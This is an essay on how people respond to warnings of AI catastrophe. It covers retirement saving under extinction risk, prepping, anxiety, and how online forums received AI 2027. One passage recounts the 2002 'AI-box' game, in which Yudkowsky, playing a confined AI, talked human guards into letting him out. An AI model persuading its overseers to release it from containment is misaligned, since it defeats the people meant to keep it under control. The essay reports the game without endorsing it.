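Some critics object to Yudkowsky's language. In a 2023 essay for *TIME*, he wrote that countries enforcing a ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing what governments might do under an international agreement, not private violence. Jeremie Harris, who shares much of his fear, still thinks that "certain things don't have to be said".

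Two cases are too few to show whether warnings make violence more likely, and any large movement may attract a few dangerous people. Such attacks are wrong, and the expected-loss argument does not support them either. Killing one executive would leave every company's models, chips and researchers in place and would discredit the people asking for a pause, so *r* would be close to zero and quite possibly negative.

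## The view that one can take the warnings seriously and live normally

Many people who think AI may soon transform or destroy the world still pay into pensions, study for degrees and have children. Some critics conclude from this that these people don't really believe what they say.

*You can't really bet on doom*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes a story by the psychologist Paul Bloom. At a festival, Bloom heard a computer science professor put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years or so at 99%. Afterwards Bloom asked him whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education. The professor dodged the questions, and Bloom guessed that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have often challenged people who predict catastrophe to bet on it.

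### Whether believers would act differently

Yudkowsky accepted one of these challenges. Caplan gave him $100, and Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives to 2030. The bet amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which makes sense for a borrower who doubts that humanity will survive that long.

Cowen suggests that people who expect a disaster should bet on falling share prices. The LessWrong post gives good reasons not to. Somebody who bets on a collapse by 2030 loses if it comes in 2032, and winnings are worthless if there are no banks left to pay them. Different disasters also require opposite bets, since share prices might soar while people gradually lost control of the economy.

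Spending is a fairer test of whether someone believes the warnings. A long holiday this year is enjoyable whatever happens in 2032, so someone who expects to die soon has a reason to spend more now. But according to the post, research on people with fatal illnesses finds only moderate changes in how they give, invest and run down their savings. Apart from medical costs, they spend much as they did before. If so, spending normally is poor evidence that someone doubts AI will kill them.

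The post attributes most of this to convention, because people have a standard plan to follow for an ordinary future but not for the end of the world. A campaigner who has sold his house to pay for a bunker will also find it harder to persuade a government minister.

Bloom's question was still a reasonable one to ask a man who says 99%. Most people who issue warnings give much lower figures, and saving is the right decision for many of them.

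### How much a saver should change

If savings have a constant chance *h* each year of becoming useless, money needed in *T* years has a weight of (1 − *h*)ᵀ, the chance that it will still be useful.

| Risk per decade | Yearly risk *h* | Weight after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Retirement spending to aim for, compared with a plan that ignores the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
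| 10% | 1.05% | 90% | 81% | 73% | about 90% |
| 50% | 6.70% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |

The last column is for someone 30 years from retirement and depends on how much they would mind being poor in old age. It assumes that halving a person's spending makes an extra dollar eight times as valuable to them, which is within the range economists commonly use. Under that assumption, a weight of one-eighth justifies planning for half as much retirement spending, relative to what the person spends now, and a weight of 73% justifies planning for about a tenth less.

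The 10% risk barely changes a sensible plan. If savings would otherwise grow by 4% a year after inflation, it lowers the expected return to 2.9%, a smaller adjustment than savers routinely make for doubts about the stock market. The 50% risk turns the same 4% into an expected loss of about 3% a year. Even then, the best amount to save is usually more than nothing, because the first few dollars saved protect against poverty. The risk also matters much less for money needed soon. Even at 50%, an emergency fund for use in two years keeps 87% of the weight it would have without the risk.

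The yearly risk may not be constant. Suppose that Christiano is right to see a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, that superintelligence would make savings useless, and that the danger would pass if it didn't appear in that year. The weight would then be 67% however far off retirement was, slightly below the 73% in the table. If the one in three chance recurred every year, the weight after 30 years would be about 1 in 190,000. A forecast for next year is therefore little help in deciding whether to save for a pension without an estimate of the risk in later decades.

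In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Mowshowitz reached much the same conclusion without the formula. He thought a small but real risk of imminent disaster should not radically change what most people do. According to a summary of the post, he recommends a normal life partly because it is good for people's state of mind, keeps their friendships and professional ties intact, and leaves them better off if the future turns out to be ordinary. He recalled that nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, were known for not saving for old age because they doubted they would reach it. Given the close calls of the Cold War, he thought they may not have been so foolish. Those who survived were worse off for not saving, but that alone doesn't show that they misjudged the odds.

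### What six AI safety experts do

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety experts how the risk had affected their finances. The table combines the accounts in Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*.

| Expert | Stated risk | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity fundamentally changes course | Saves as much as he can |
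| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within a decade | Has contributed nothing for about ten years |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, potentially within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades, including 5% in the next few years | Saves more than before |
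| Andreas Kirsch | A catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely within five years without adequate precautions | Has not changed his plans |

Yampolskiy argued that a 99.9% chance of extinction leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, in which case he would rather not be poor. His case is stronger than that if the risk is spread evenly over a century. A 50% risk in each decade compounds to 99.9% over ten decades, so someone 20 years from retirement would have about a 25% chance of living to need the money, far more than 0.1%.

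On that reading, Yampolskiy and Soares expect about the same danger over the next ten years, yet Yampolskiy saves as much as possible and Soares saves nothing. The difference must come from something else, such as what they already own or how much they fear poverty. Soares doesn't regard the end as certain. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* quotes him as saying, "I do everything I can to stop this eventuality." Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, also reported his decision to stop saving for retirement (a 401(k) is an American retirement account run through an employer).

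Six people are too few to show how risk estimates affect saving, and Business Insider warned that they may not represent AI researchers in general. But they count against the idea that a sincere believer would obviously stop saving.

People who put money into a pension also give up less freedom than it seems. A commenter on *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Americans can take money out of retirement accounts in an emergency and pay the tax later. The accounts also have some protection from bankruptcy and lawsuits. People whose employers match their contributions turn down part of their pay if they stop contributing.

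### If AI makes people rich

Savings could also become useless if AI and robotics produce plenty for everyone. Musk expects this and has told people not to worry about saving for retirement. Dagens PS reports that Olivia Mitchell, a pensions researcher at the Wharton business school, objects that greater wealth doesn't guarantee everyone a share.

For the formula it doesn't matter whether savings become useless through extinction or through abundance, so *h* should cover both. But AI might also take most people's jobs without making them rich, and then they would have to live on what they owned. Suppose someone expects these outcomes by the time they retire:

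- a 30% chance of a catastrophe that makes savings useless
- a 20% chance of abundance that everyone shares
- a 20% chance that most jobs disappear and people live on their savings
- a 30% chance of a fairly ordinary world.

If an extra dollar is worth four times as much as usual to a person with no wage, the total weight on savings is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.1. In this example, a person who thinks their savings are as likely to be useless as useful should still save slightly more than someone who has never thought about AI, for whom the weight is 1. The figures are invented, and a smaller chance of mass unemployment would reverse the result.

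Gleave fears that he may not be able to earn a living later, so he has bought shares in companies that could gain from AI, including the chip makers Micron and SK Hynix. About half of his investments are in broad global funds. He told Business Insider that if AI has little effect, he will lose money on the shares but have many years of earnings to make up the loss. His plan works only if owning shares still entitles people to something after AI has transformed the economy, which is likely in some of the futures he fears but doubtful in others.

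Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong readers whether they had stopped saving, cut their hours or started on the things they wanted to do before they died. The post, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, appeared on 18 November 2026, two weeks after METR's report on Anthropic. The first two replies favoured saving. One commenter argued that anyone who feared ending up in a permanent underclass should be trying to stay out of it. The other had become more careful with money, and wrote that a person with an 80% chance of being dead in two years "still need[s] a plan for the other 20%". Mint reports that seven experts in finance and AI told Business Insider in January that people should keep saving.

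### Choices that are hard to undo

Someone who saves too little for two years can save more afterwards. Leaving university, selling a house or deciding against children is harder to reverse, so justifying any of these takes more confidence in a forecast.

The forecasts have not been steady enough to base major life decisions on. Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on how to respond to short timelines, wrote *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in December 2024, when his median date for AGI was 2027. In February 2026 he added a note saying that his median had moved to the end of 2029 and that his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish. By November 2026, in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thought the median for superintelligence was perhaps early 2028 without a slowdown. The milestones differ slightly, but a student who had left a degree because of the first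 post might have regretted it in February and felt vindicated in November.

The later post is mainly advice for people who already work on AI safety. Jurkovic thinks most of those in non-technical roles have plans that are unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months, and he wants them to push for a pause or an aggressive slowdown instead. If he is right, they have a strong reason to change what they do at work, but that doesn't necessarily mean they should withdraw all their pension savings.

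The saving formula also applies to education. If the financial benefits of a four-year degree are spread evenly over the 40 years after graduation, the degree keeps about 78% of its value at a risk of 10% per decade and about 26% at a risk of 50% per decade. Shorter courses and skills that pay off quickly lose much less. These figures leave out the pleasure of studying, and students can often keep the option of returning by taking a leave of absence.

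Deciding whether to have children is harder. Mowshowitz thinks that having them, like saving and building a career, remains valuable across a wide range of futures. A parent might add that several good years are worth having even if a catastrophe follows. Someone who expects those years to end in terror, or who thinks it wrong to expose a child to such a great danger, could reasonably disagree. A 28-year-old can compromise by waiting, but a woman of 41 who waits may lose the chance to have children.

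### Preparing a household

On 21 November 2026 the *New York Times* published an article by Ron Lieber about AI emergencies. According to Madhavapeddy (2026), in *AI 'prepping' for the medium term*, Lieber worked out how his family would get through a week in Brooklyn if American infrastructure went offline. Palfrey (2026), who works at the MacArthur Foundation, a large American grant-maker, wrote in *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?* that friends and relatives sent him many emails with the article. He describes Lieber as not prone to excess worry. Palfrey bought a battery pack, but he thinks the real answer is legal limits on what AI companies can do.

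Preparations like these are for disruption that people survive. *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the point clearly. There is little point in preparing if life carries on as usual, and preparation can't help if everybody dies. It is useful in between, for instance in a cyberattack or a pandemic that somebody created with AI. The post favours things that are cheap, useful in many emergencies and don't depend on guessing what will happen:

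- a reusable respirator with spare filters, at roughly £20 to £40
- a password manager, two-factor authentication and backups
- an agreement with family and close friends to confirm any urgent request for money through a second channel
- a modest stock of food, water, medicine and batteries.

Most of these precautions are easy to justify because they are cheap. If having a respirator in a severe pandemic would be worth £4,000 to its owner, paying £40 for one makes sense if the chance of such a pandemic is above 1%. The agreement with relatives is free and already useful, because AI can imitate voices.

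Governments have given similar advice, but for emergencies in general. *33 Countries Are Telling Their Citizens to Stockpile Supplies As Threats Multiply* (2026), from the conservative American site PJ Media, reports that Britain urged households to keep three days of food and nine litres of bottled water. The international guidance it describes covers severe weather, cyberattacks and war. Madhavapeddy adds that on 2 December Britain advised people to open a second bank account in case of a cyber shutdown. This advice doesn't show that these governments expect superintelligence to kill anyone.

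Some people go further. Antena 3's *„Tehnologia a devenit malefică”*, a Romanian account of another *New York Times* report, describes Liz Howard, a cybersecurity expert in California with hundreds of thousands of followers. She and others teach people to download all of Wikipedia, talk by radio when phone masts fail and keep devices in signal-blocking pouches. Howard puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10%. A copy of Wikipedia wouldn't help prevent extinction, but it might help during the power cuts and network failures that worry many of her viewers.

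### Advice on anxiety

Jenny and Justin Matthews, a married couple who treat anxiety, think concern about AI is reasonable and becomes a problem when it takes over a person's day. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), they said they had seen more clients who were anxious about AI. Justin Matthews described people so preoccupied with what-if scenarios that they are no longer present with their friends and family.

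The couple suggest reading less about AI, reading out of curiosity rather than fear, and putting time and energy into things one can control. For physical symptoms such as a tight chest, Jenny Matthews recommends an exercise in which people name five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste.

This is sensible advice for a frightened person whether or not the danger is real, so calming down is not evidence that the warnings are wrong. Jenny Matthews also told people to concentrate on what they can control "until we have more concrete, undeniable information in front of us". That advice is fine for an individual trying to cope, but governments that followed it would be doing what Yudkowsky warned against when he argued that no undeniable signal would come in time.

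### Evidence that people have changed their plans

The surveys mostly measure feelings. In one cited by CBS News, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. The question covers every kind of concern. The students CBS interviewed talked about privacy and reliance on AI, and Justin Matthews thought much of the anxiety came from uncertainty about jobs. A survey like this can't show whether anyone saved less or put off having a child.

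Research on earlier fears suggests that such effects are possible. In the 1980s the economist Joel Slemrod found that Americans saved less when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater. He and the political scientist Bruce Russett later found a similar pattern in individuals' survey answers. The first result is weaker evidence than the second because many other things that affect saving changed over the same decades. A 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries found that about 39% were hesitant to have children because of climate change, though some of them may still have children later.

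Interest rates give a rough indication of what investors believe about AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected either extinction or explosive growth, they would see less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would rise. Rates at the time were too low to fit either expectation. Rates also respond to government borrowing and inflation, so a rise since then would not prove that investors had become worried about AI.

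The more specific evidence is anecdotal. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter was saving less, had stopped putting off things they had always wanted to do, and thought they were less likely to have biological children. Krueger has chosen not to have any, according to Dagens PS, and has turned down well-paid jobs in the AI industry. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, describes Silicon Valley workers who think the risk is high and are spending their money quickly, taking a lot of drugs and telling their relatives not to save. In 2025 *Forbes* reported on students who had left Harvard and MIT because of AI, including one who feared she might not live to graduate.

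These stories show that some people have changed their lives, but they probably make such changes seem more common than they are. Newspapers are more likely to write about a worker who spends everything because she expects the world to end than one who increases her pension contribution by 1%. Researchers could get a better answer by asking the same people every year about their risk estimates and their actual savings, enrolment and family plans. They would have to separate fear of extinction from fear of unemployment, since the two can push saving in opposite directions.

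### Whether calm is a form of denial

C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer and literary scholar, considered a similar problem in his 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age". He told readers to live as they would have lived when plague struck London almost every year. They were all going to die anyway, he argued, and the atomic bomb only added one more way to die early. He said that if a bomb fell, they should be working, teaching, bathing the children or playing darts, "not huddled together like frightened sheep and thinking about bombs".

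Lewis's comparison understates the danger if the higher estimates for AI are right. A 35-year-old in a rich country has a chance of roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of dying in a given year. A 10% risk per decade would add about 1.05% a year, at least five times as much. The loss would also include everyone who might have lived later. Lewis's answer was that nature would run down in the end and that people had a home beyond it, which won't console readers who don't share his faith. His practical point, that dread makes the remaining time worse and does nothing to lower the risk, doesn't depend on his religion.

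Critics reply that living calmly and normally can itself be a form of denial. Comfortable people have an obvious motive to accept a calculation that supports changing nothing. Sociologists use the term *socially organised denial* for the shared habits that allow a community to avoid talking about a danger it knows about. The saving formula could also become an excuse, because it only covers what is best for the saver. Someone could correctly work out that they should keep paying into a pension and then wrongly conclude that they have dealt with the warnings about AI.

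One way to tell a considered decision from denial is to ask what would change it. People who can't think of anything have a weaker case that their decision is considered. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) argued that alarmed people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrived and the situation still felt "basically like it does today", meaning June 2025. He admitted that he couldn't define that phrase precisely. He compared the condition to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell shares once their price falls to a set level. People who live normally could set a condition of their own, such as an AI system that its operators fail to shut down for several days.

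Mowshowitz is a good counterexample to the claim that people can stay calm only by ignoring the warnings. He writes about AI for a living and puts the risk at about 70%. In November 2026 he flew to Las Vegas for a holiday unrelated to AI, in the same week that he told readers that systems able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year. In his Thanksgiving newsletter, *AI #196*, he was thankful that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". He wrote that he didn't know whether he could do the work without his wife and family.

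His example is less help to people who take the therapists' advice to read less, keep up their pensions and do nothing more. They may be right to do so if they think the danger is small or that they can't affect it. But someone who accepts Mowshowitz's 70% estimate and sees something useful to do would need a better reason than peace of mind for doing nothing.

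## How online communities receive arguments about the singularity

Before newspapers took much interest in the singularity, people argued about it by email and on a handful of websites. These communities reward different kinds of reply, so one can treat a text as a careful forecast while another treats it as a running joke.

### From the Extropians to LessWrong

The Extropians, a mostly Californian group co-founded by the philosopher Max More, started an email list in 1991. They hoped to live indefinitely, settle space and make themselves more intelligent, and one of their stated principles was "dynamic optimism". Subscribers included Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and a teenage Yudkowsky, who then wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible. Some of the best-known arguments against building superintelligence therefore come from people who were once enthusiasts.

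In 2001 Yudkowsky set up his own mailing list, SL4. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he devised for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. The list was for people no longer surprised by such ideas, so saying that the singularity sounded like science fiction would not have counted as an objection there. In 2002 Yudkowsky played an "AI-box" game with two people from the list. He played an AI locked in a computer, and the other player was a guard who had to keep talking to him for at least two hours. Both guards let him out. He never published the transcripts and lost two of three later games, so the results show only that one person can sometimes talk another into letting him out.

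LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009, grew out of a blog he shared with Hanson. Its readers include programmers, students and much of the AI safety field. In a good reply there, the writer gives probabilities, says what would change their mind and answers the best version of the other side's argument. Members vote on posts and comments, and votes from people with high scores count for more, which gives the most influence to people who have pleased earlier members. Since 2022 readers have been able to vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject.

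In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko wrote a post imagining a future AI that would punish anyone who had known it might exist and hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, partly because it had frightened some readers. The ban was a mistake, because it made "Roko's basilisk" far better known than it would otherwise have been.

### Hacker News, Reddit and X

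Hacker News belongs to Y Combinator, a start-up investment firm that Altman ran from 2014 to 2019. Most of its users are programmers or work for technology companies. They can vote comments up, but must earn points before they can vote them down. Enough complaints will hide a comment. The site's guidelines ask people not to post shallow dismissals of other people's work. A good reply usually comes from someone who has used the technology and can say where it fails.

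Reddit consists of thousands of separate forums moderated by volunteers. Anyone with an account can normally vote, and every vote counts the same. r/Futurology grew very large after Reddit began subscribing new users to it automatically in 2014, so it gets many casual readers who have seen only a headline. r/singularity was a small forum for enthusiasts until ChatGPT brought in millions of people, many of them worried about their jobs. Some of the enthusiasts left for r/accelerate, whose moderators ban people who want AI to slow down. In 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that r/accelerate's moderators had also banned more than 100 users who seemed to have developed delusions while talking to chatbots. r/ControlProblem is much smaller and focuses on keeping advanced AI under human control. For a time, its moderators made newcomers pass a short quiz before they could post.

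r/SneerClub existed to make fun of LessWrong. Many of its regulars moved to an independent site, awful.systems, after a dispute between Reddit and its moderators in 2023. The rules there say that it isn't a debate club, so a patient rebuttal misses the point and a good joke does not.

X shows each user a different feed, which software chooses largely by predicting what that user will respond to. X also places replies from paying subscribers higher and shares revenue with accounts that attract a lot of engagement. An angry reply from a paying user can therefore appear above a correction by an expert who doesn't pay.

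### AI 2027

The discussions compared here came from web searches, not a random sample. The fullest is the Hacker News thread *AI 2027* (Tenoke, 2025), which opened on the day the scenario came out and received 949 points and 621 comments. About twenty comments on the second and fifth pages of ranked comments started a new discussion. The table sorts these comments by their main point, though several would fit in more than one row.

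| Main point of the comment | Second page | Fifth page |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not develop like this | 1 | 5 |
| The scenario is fiction or a joke | 3 | 2 |
| The writers' motives, credentials or politics are suspect | 2 | 1 |
| The scenario or its research deserves credit | 2 | 1 |
| What people should do | 1 | 1 |
| The scenario is frightening | 1 | 0 |

About two-thirds of these comments are rejections of some kind. Arguments about AI itself are more common on the lower-ranked page, although the guidelines are supposed to favour them. Two pages are too few to show that voters preferred jokes, and the top comment in the thread was serious. In it, Vegenoid argued that the models of 2025 were not radically different from those of 2023 and still failed at large tasks in mostly the same way. People who replied discussed whether a system that predicts the next word can plan ahead. One of them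 cited Anthropic's finding that a model chose a rhyme before writing the line.

Many of the objections on the fifth page of Tenoke's thread drew on the commenters' own work. A PHP programmer called ahofmann said that GPT-4 had frightened him when it came out, but that he now lost time repairing "good-looking garbage" and that his job was very secure. A web developer on the thread thought AI was close to automating 60% to 80% of what he had done by hand two years earlier. Both were probably describing their own jobs accurately, but neither job is much of a guide to what AI researchers can automate.

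Commenters argued about credentials without reaching agreement. One user asked why the biggest predictions always come from people who aren't deeply involved in the technology. Somebody answered with a list of the writers' careers, including Kokotajlo's two years at OpenAI. Another user replied that people who make a living by talking about technology have almost no credibility. Several others pointed out that the scenario came with separate research papers, which most commenters seemed not to have opened.

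On LessWrong and similar sites, members argued over details that outsiders would hardly notice. *Comments on “AI 2027”* objected that the title would make the warning look false just before people needed it, because the writers' own median dates for an AI that codes better than any human were 2028, 2030 and 2033. One of the team replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began, and that changing it after more than a year's work would have taken a lot of effort. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, also predicted a backlash if the dates slipped. It added that nobody involved was more than 95% sure of transformative AI within twenty years. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Manuel called the scenario the best-researched of its kind that he knew, and asked for good critiques of it.

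In *Came across this fuckin disaster on Ye Olde LinkedIn*, a user of awful.systems copied a glowing endorsement of the scenario from LinkedIn and inserted jeers after the writers' names, "lel" after Kokotajlo's and "LMAOU" after Alexander's. The joke only works for readers who already know who the writers are and find them ridiculous. A thread on the social network Nostr that opened with the words *Absolutely horrifying and yet entirely believable AIpocalypse porn* was more good-humoured. One person there hadn't read the scenario but supposed that an AI would, "so I guess they're winning".

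### Distress and the question of what to do

The most personal replies appeared on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, where a reader of the scenario wrote in serious distress. Some commenters tried to help. One thought a comment section was the wrong place for somebody in that state, and another called this unkind because not everyone has a close friend or a professional to talk to. A voting system does little for such a person, since readers can vote for the cleverest answer and no one is responsible for checking on them the next day.

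Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about what someone who believed the *AI 2027* scenario would be obliged to do. One suggested that the only logical conclusion was a violent campaign against AI. Others disagreed, partly because they thought mainstream climate activists had achieved much more than eco-terrorists. They also thought that the people behind the scenario were already doing something major by working on the problem nearly full-time.

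In the Hacker News thread, someone asked what they were supposed to do even if they believed every word, since they expected political organisation to delay AI by a couple of months at best. Another user answered that governments had already restrained human cloning and biological weapons, and that defeatism was self-fulfilling. The same argument took up much more of a later Hacker News discussion about *AI 2040: Plan A*, where commenters also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, at which biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering. Plenty of people still dismissed that scenario as creative writing, but it was a plan, so readers had more reason to ask whether it would work than they do with a prediction, which they mostly judge on whether it is true.

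### Shumer's essay and Coxon's post

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells AI writing software, published an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". He told readers outside the industry that AI could now do most of his technical work and would soon do much of theirs. The encyclopaedia article about the essay quotes Paulo Carvao, who wrote in *Forbes* that it "reads at times like a sales pitch" because it urged people to pay for the most advanced tools. The *Guardian* noted that Shumer had once promoted a model as the best of its kind when it was not.

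The blogger Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked Shumer's essay claim by claim and found almost nothing false, but objected that Shumer had left out the caveats. On Hacker News, technology workers shared blog posts that disputed Shumer's account of how well AI writes software. A second submission of the essay there, *Something Big Is Happening* (jdkee), had 4 points and three comments after an hour. One comment only pointed to the earlier thread. Another responded to the claim that AI rivals junior lawyers by noting that the user is the one who gets sued when the AI makes a mistake.

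Coxon's post reached people who had never heard of LessWrong. Understanding AI noted that the singer Sheryl Crow mentioned it on Instagram and that the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Fortune asked, "So what do we do about it?" Critics on X soon focused on Coxon's connections. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, was more shocked by the replies from Anthropic staff than by the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he treated Hubinger's agreement with Coxon as almost a confession. LessWrong readers had known for years roughly what Hubinger thought, and Fournes told them on the site that week that this was the chance they had dreamed of.

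People questioned the motives behind all three texts. They accused the *AI 2027* team of making a living from talk, and pointed out that Shumer had software to sell and that Coxon had friends in AI safety.

### The case for going faster

Some people read the same forecasts and hope they come true. On Hacker News, mchusma liked that the scenario's better ending has a robot economy, a cure for ageing and uploaded minds by 2030. It isn't clear how serious the comment was. Someone else replied that the scenario ignored the difficulty of manufacturing enough chips.

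The organised version of this hope is *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, which began on X in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos". He argues that life and intelligence tend to spread by finding better ways to use energy, and that people should help this along. That is a weak reason by itself, because a natural tendency can harm people. The investor Marc Andreessen made a more practical argument in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that AI will save lives, so deaths caused by slowing it down are "a form of murder".

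The argument against delaying superintelligence is strongest for people who are old or ill. If superintelligence would either end death from disease and ageing or kill everyone, a person who cares only about their own survival should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than roughly their own chance of dying that year. That chance is about 0.1% for a 20-year-old American and about 5% for an 80-year-old, so the two could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a pause. Bostrom reasoned along these lines in his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He thought it might be best to move quickly until such a system was nearly ready and then pause briefly. The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born and assumes a cure for disease and ageing,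 which is not guaranteed.

Others hope AI will free them from work. A person in a dull or painful job loses little if a machine takes it, provided the income continues. The main reason to doubt that it will, given by a commenter in the *AI 2040* discussion, is that rulers who have robots no longer need people's labour and may not feel obliged to feed them.

Accelerationists also fear concentrated power. If only governments and a few approved companies are allowed to use advanced AI, they could dominate everyone else. Some people who worry about misaligned AI share this fear. One of them, in the *AI 2027* thread, proposed building a model that met safety criteria and giving everyone a copy, so that no group gained by hoarding it. That would protect against a human coup, but it would be a disaster if the safety criteria had missed something, because nobody could recall the copies.

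### Studies of online discussion

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how the AI safety community forms its beliefs by analysing four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might meet the arguments on a forum, get career advice from the same network, win one of its prizes and then publish research that forum members discuss. The study is qualitative, so it describes a mechanism but doesn't measure how much anyone's opinion changed. Most academic fields recruit students in a similar way.

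Two computational studies cover much more text but contain less about extinction. Qi and colleagues (2024) collected 33,912 comments from 388 Reddit forums, posted between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. Software grouped the comments by topic and rated them as positive or negative. Opinion was more polarised in technology forums than elsewhere. Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) studied about 3 million Twitter posts on generative AI from January 2019 to March 2023 and sorted the users by occupation. Most groups were positive, and people whose jobs were more exposed to AI tended to be more positive. Illustrators were the main exception, mostly because companies had trained models on artists' work.

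Software that rates sentiment has trouble with the sarcasm these communities enjoy. When one commenter called *AI 2027* mostly fantasy, somebody replied, "Website design is nice, though," which a program could easily count as praise. Both studies also ended more than three years before Coxon's post, when far fewer people were thinking about extinction.

### Why the comments don't represent the readers

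Most people who read a discussion never write in it. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the tweets by American adults. On the two Hacker News pages sorted above, one critic of AI safety alone wrote at least six comments. A reader who counts comments instead of people will overestimate how common such a view is.

Early votes also influence later ones. In an experiment on a news discussion site, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an upvote as soon as they appeared. The next person to see such a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Comments given a random downvote mostly recovered because other users corrected it. A high score can therefore partly reflect who happened to vote first.

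The software that ranks posts on X (formerly Twitter) favours angry posts. Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts it chose for about 800 users in February 2023 with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62% of those the software chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Users said they did not prefer the political posts the software chose. X has changed the software since then, so the exact figures may be out of date.

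Some comments are written by AI. In 2025, the public learned that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview over four months. The forum has strict rules and active moderators, yet its members argued with the accounts as though they were human. Nobody knows what share of comments about AI is machine-written, and commenters now accuse each other, and the writers of scenarios, of using AI to write.

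The number of views on Coxon's post doesn't measure agreement with it, because people also open posts that they think are absurd. Fortune wrote after the post that "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly", but a crowd's judgement is most reliable when its members form their opinions separately, and people on X can see what others think before forming their own.

### Better informed, more alike, or both

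Regular members of these communities do learn things. The LessWrong critics of *AI 2027* knew its writers' forecasts, while many people elsewhere thought the whole team expected superhuman AI in 2027. On Hacker News, people who build software corrected each other about what the tools could do that month. A shared vocabulary also saves time, since people who already know what a median is don't need a forecast explained.

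The same vocabulary can make opinions more alike. People who learned to think about AI from the same essays will tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* people have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average estimate is only as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With 1,000 members and a correlation of 0.2, that comes to about five. Doubling the membership would hardly help. The formula applies equally to sceptics who all work with the same coding tools and to people who mock LessWrong together. Some members know they have this problem. When a Hacker News user said that he used the models daily and agreed with Alexander, another told him that he was a regular reader of Alexander's blog and therefore biased, then admitted to having the same bias.

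Disagreement within a group only partly protects it from shared mistakes. LessWrong members argue constantly about dates and probabilities, but a newcomer may not notice that most of them accept the same framework. Someone who thinks the framework is wrong has to write a much longer comment than someone who wants to move a forecast by two years, and may decide not to bother.

Old predictions are a better test of these communities than the quality of their conversation. In 2021 Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like" on LessWrong, and admirers credit him with foreseeing chatbots that reason step by step and American limits on chip exports. Critics on Hacker News replied that he had also expected models to take about a year to train, and that a long article full of safe claims will always look mostly right. A Hacker News user, abecedarius, said that a five-year prediction he made there in 2021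 came true more than a year early, and that almost everyone else in that discussion had expected less progress. In April 2025 another user, ahofmann, predicted that AI tools would get "slightly, or quite a bit better" and that artificial general intelligence would not happen, and he promised to come back in two years.

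## How much of the public believes the warnings

Opinion polls reach people who never post a comment. In 2026, poll estimates of the share of Americans who see AI as a danger to humanity's survival ranged from 27% to 73%. Most of that range probably comes from question wording, since some polls count everyone who can't rule out a catastrophe and others count only people who expect one.

### The main polls

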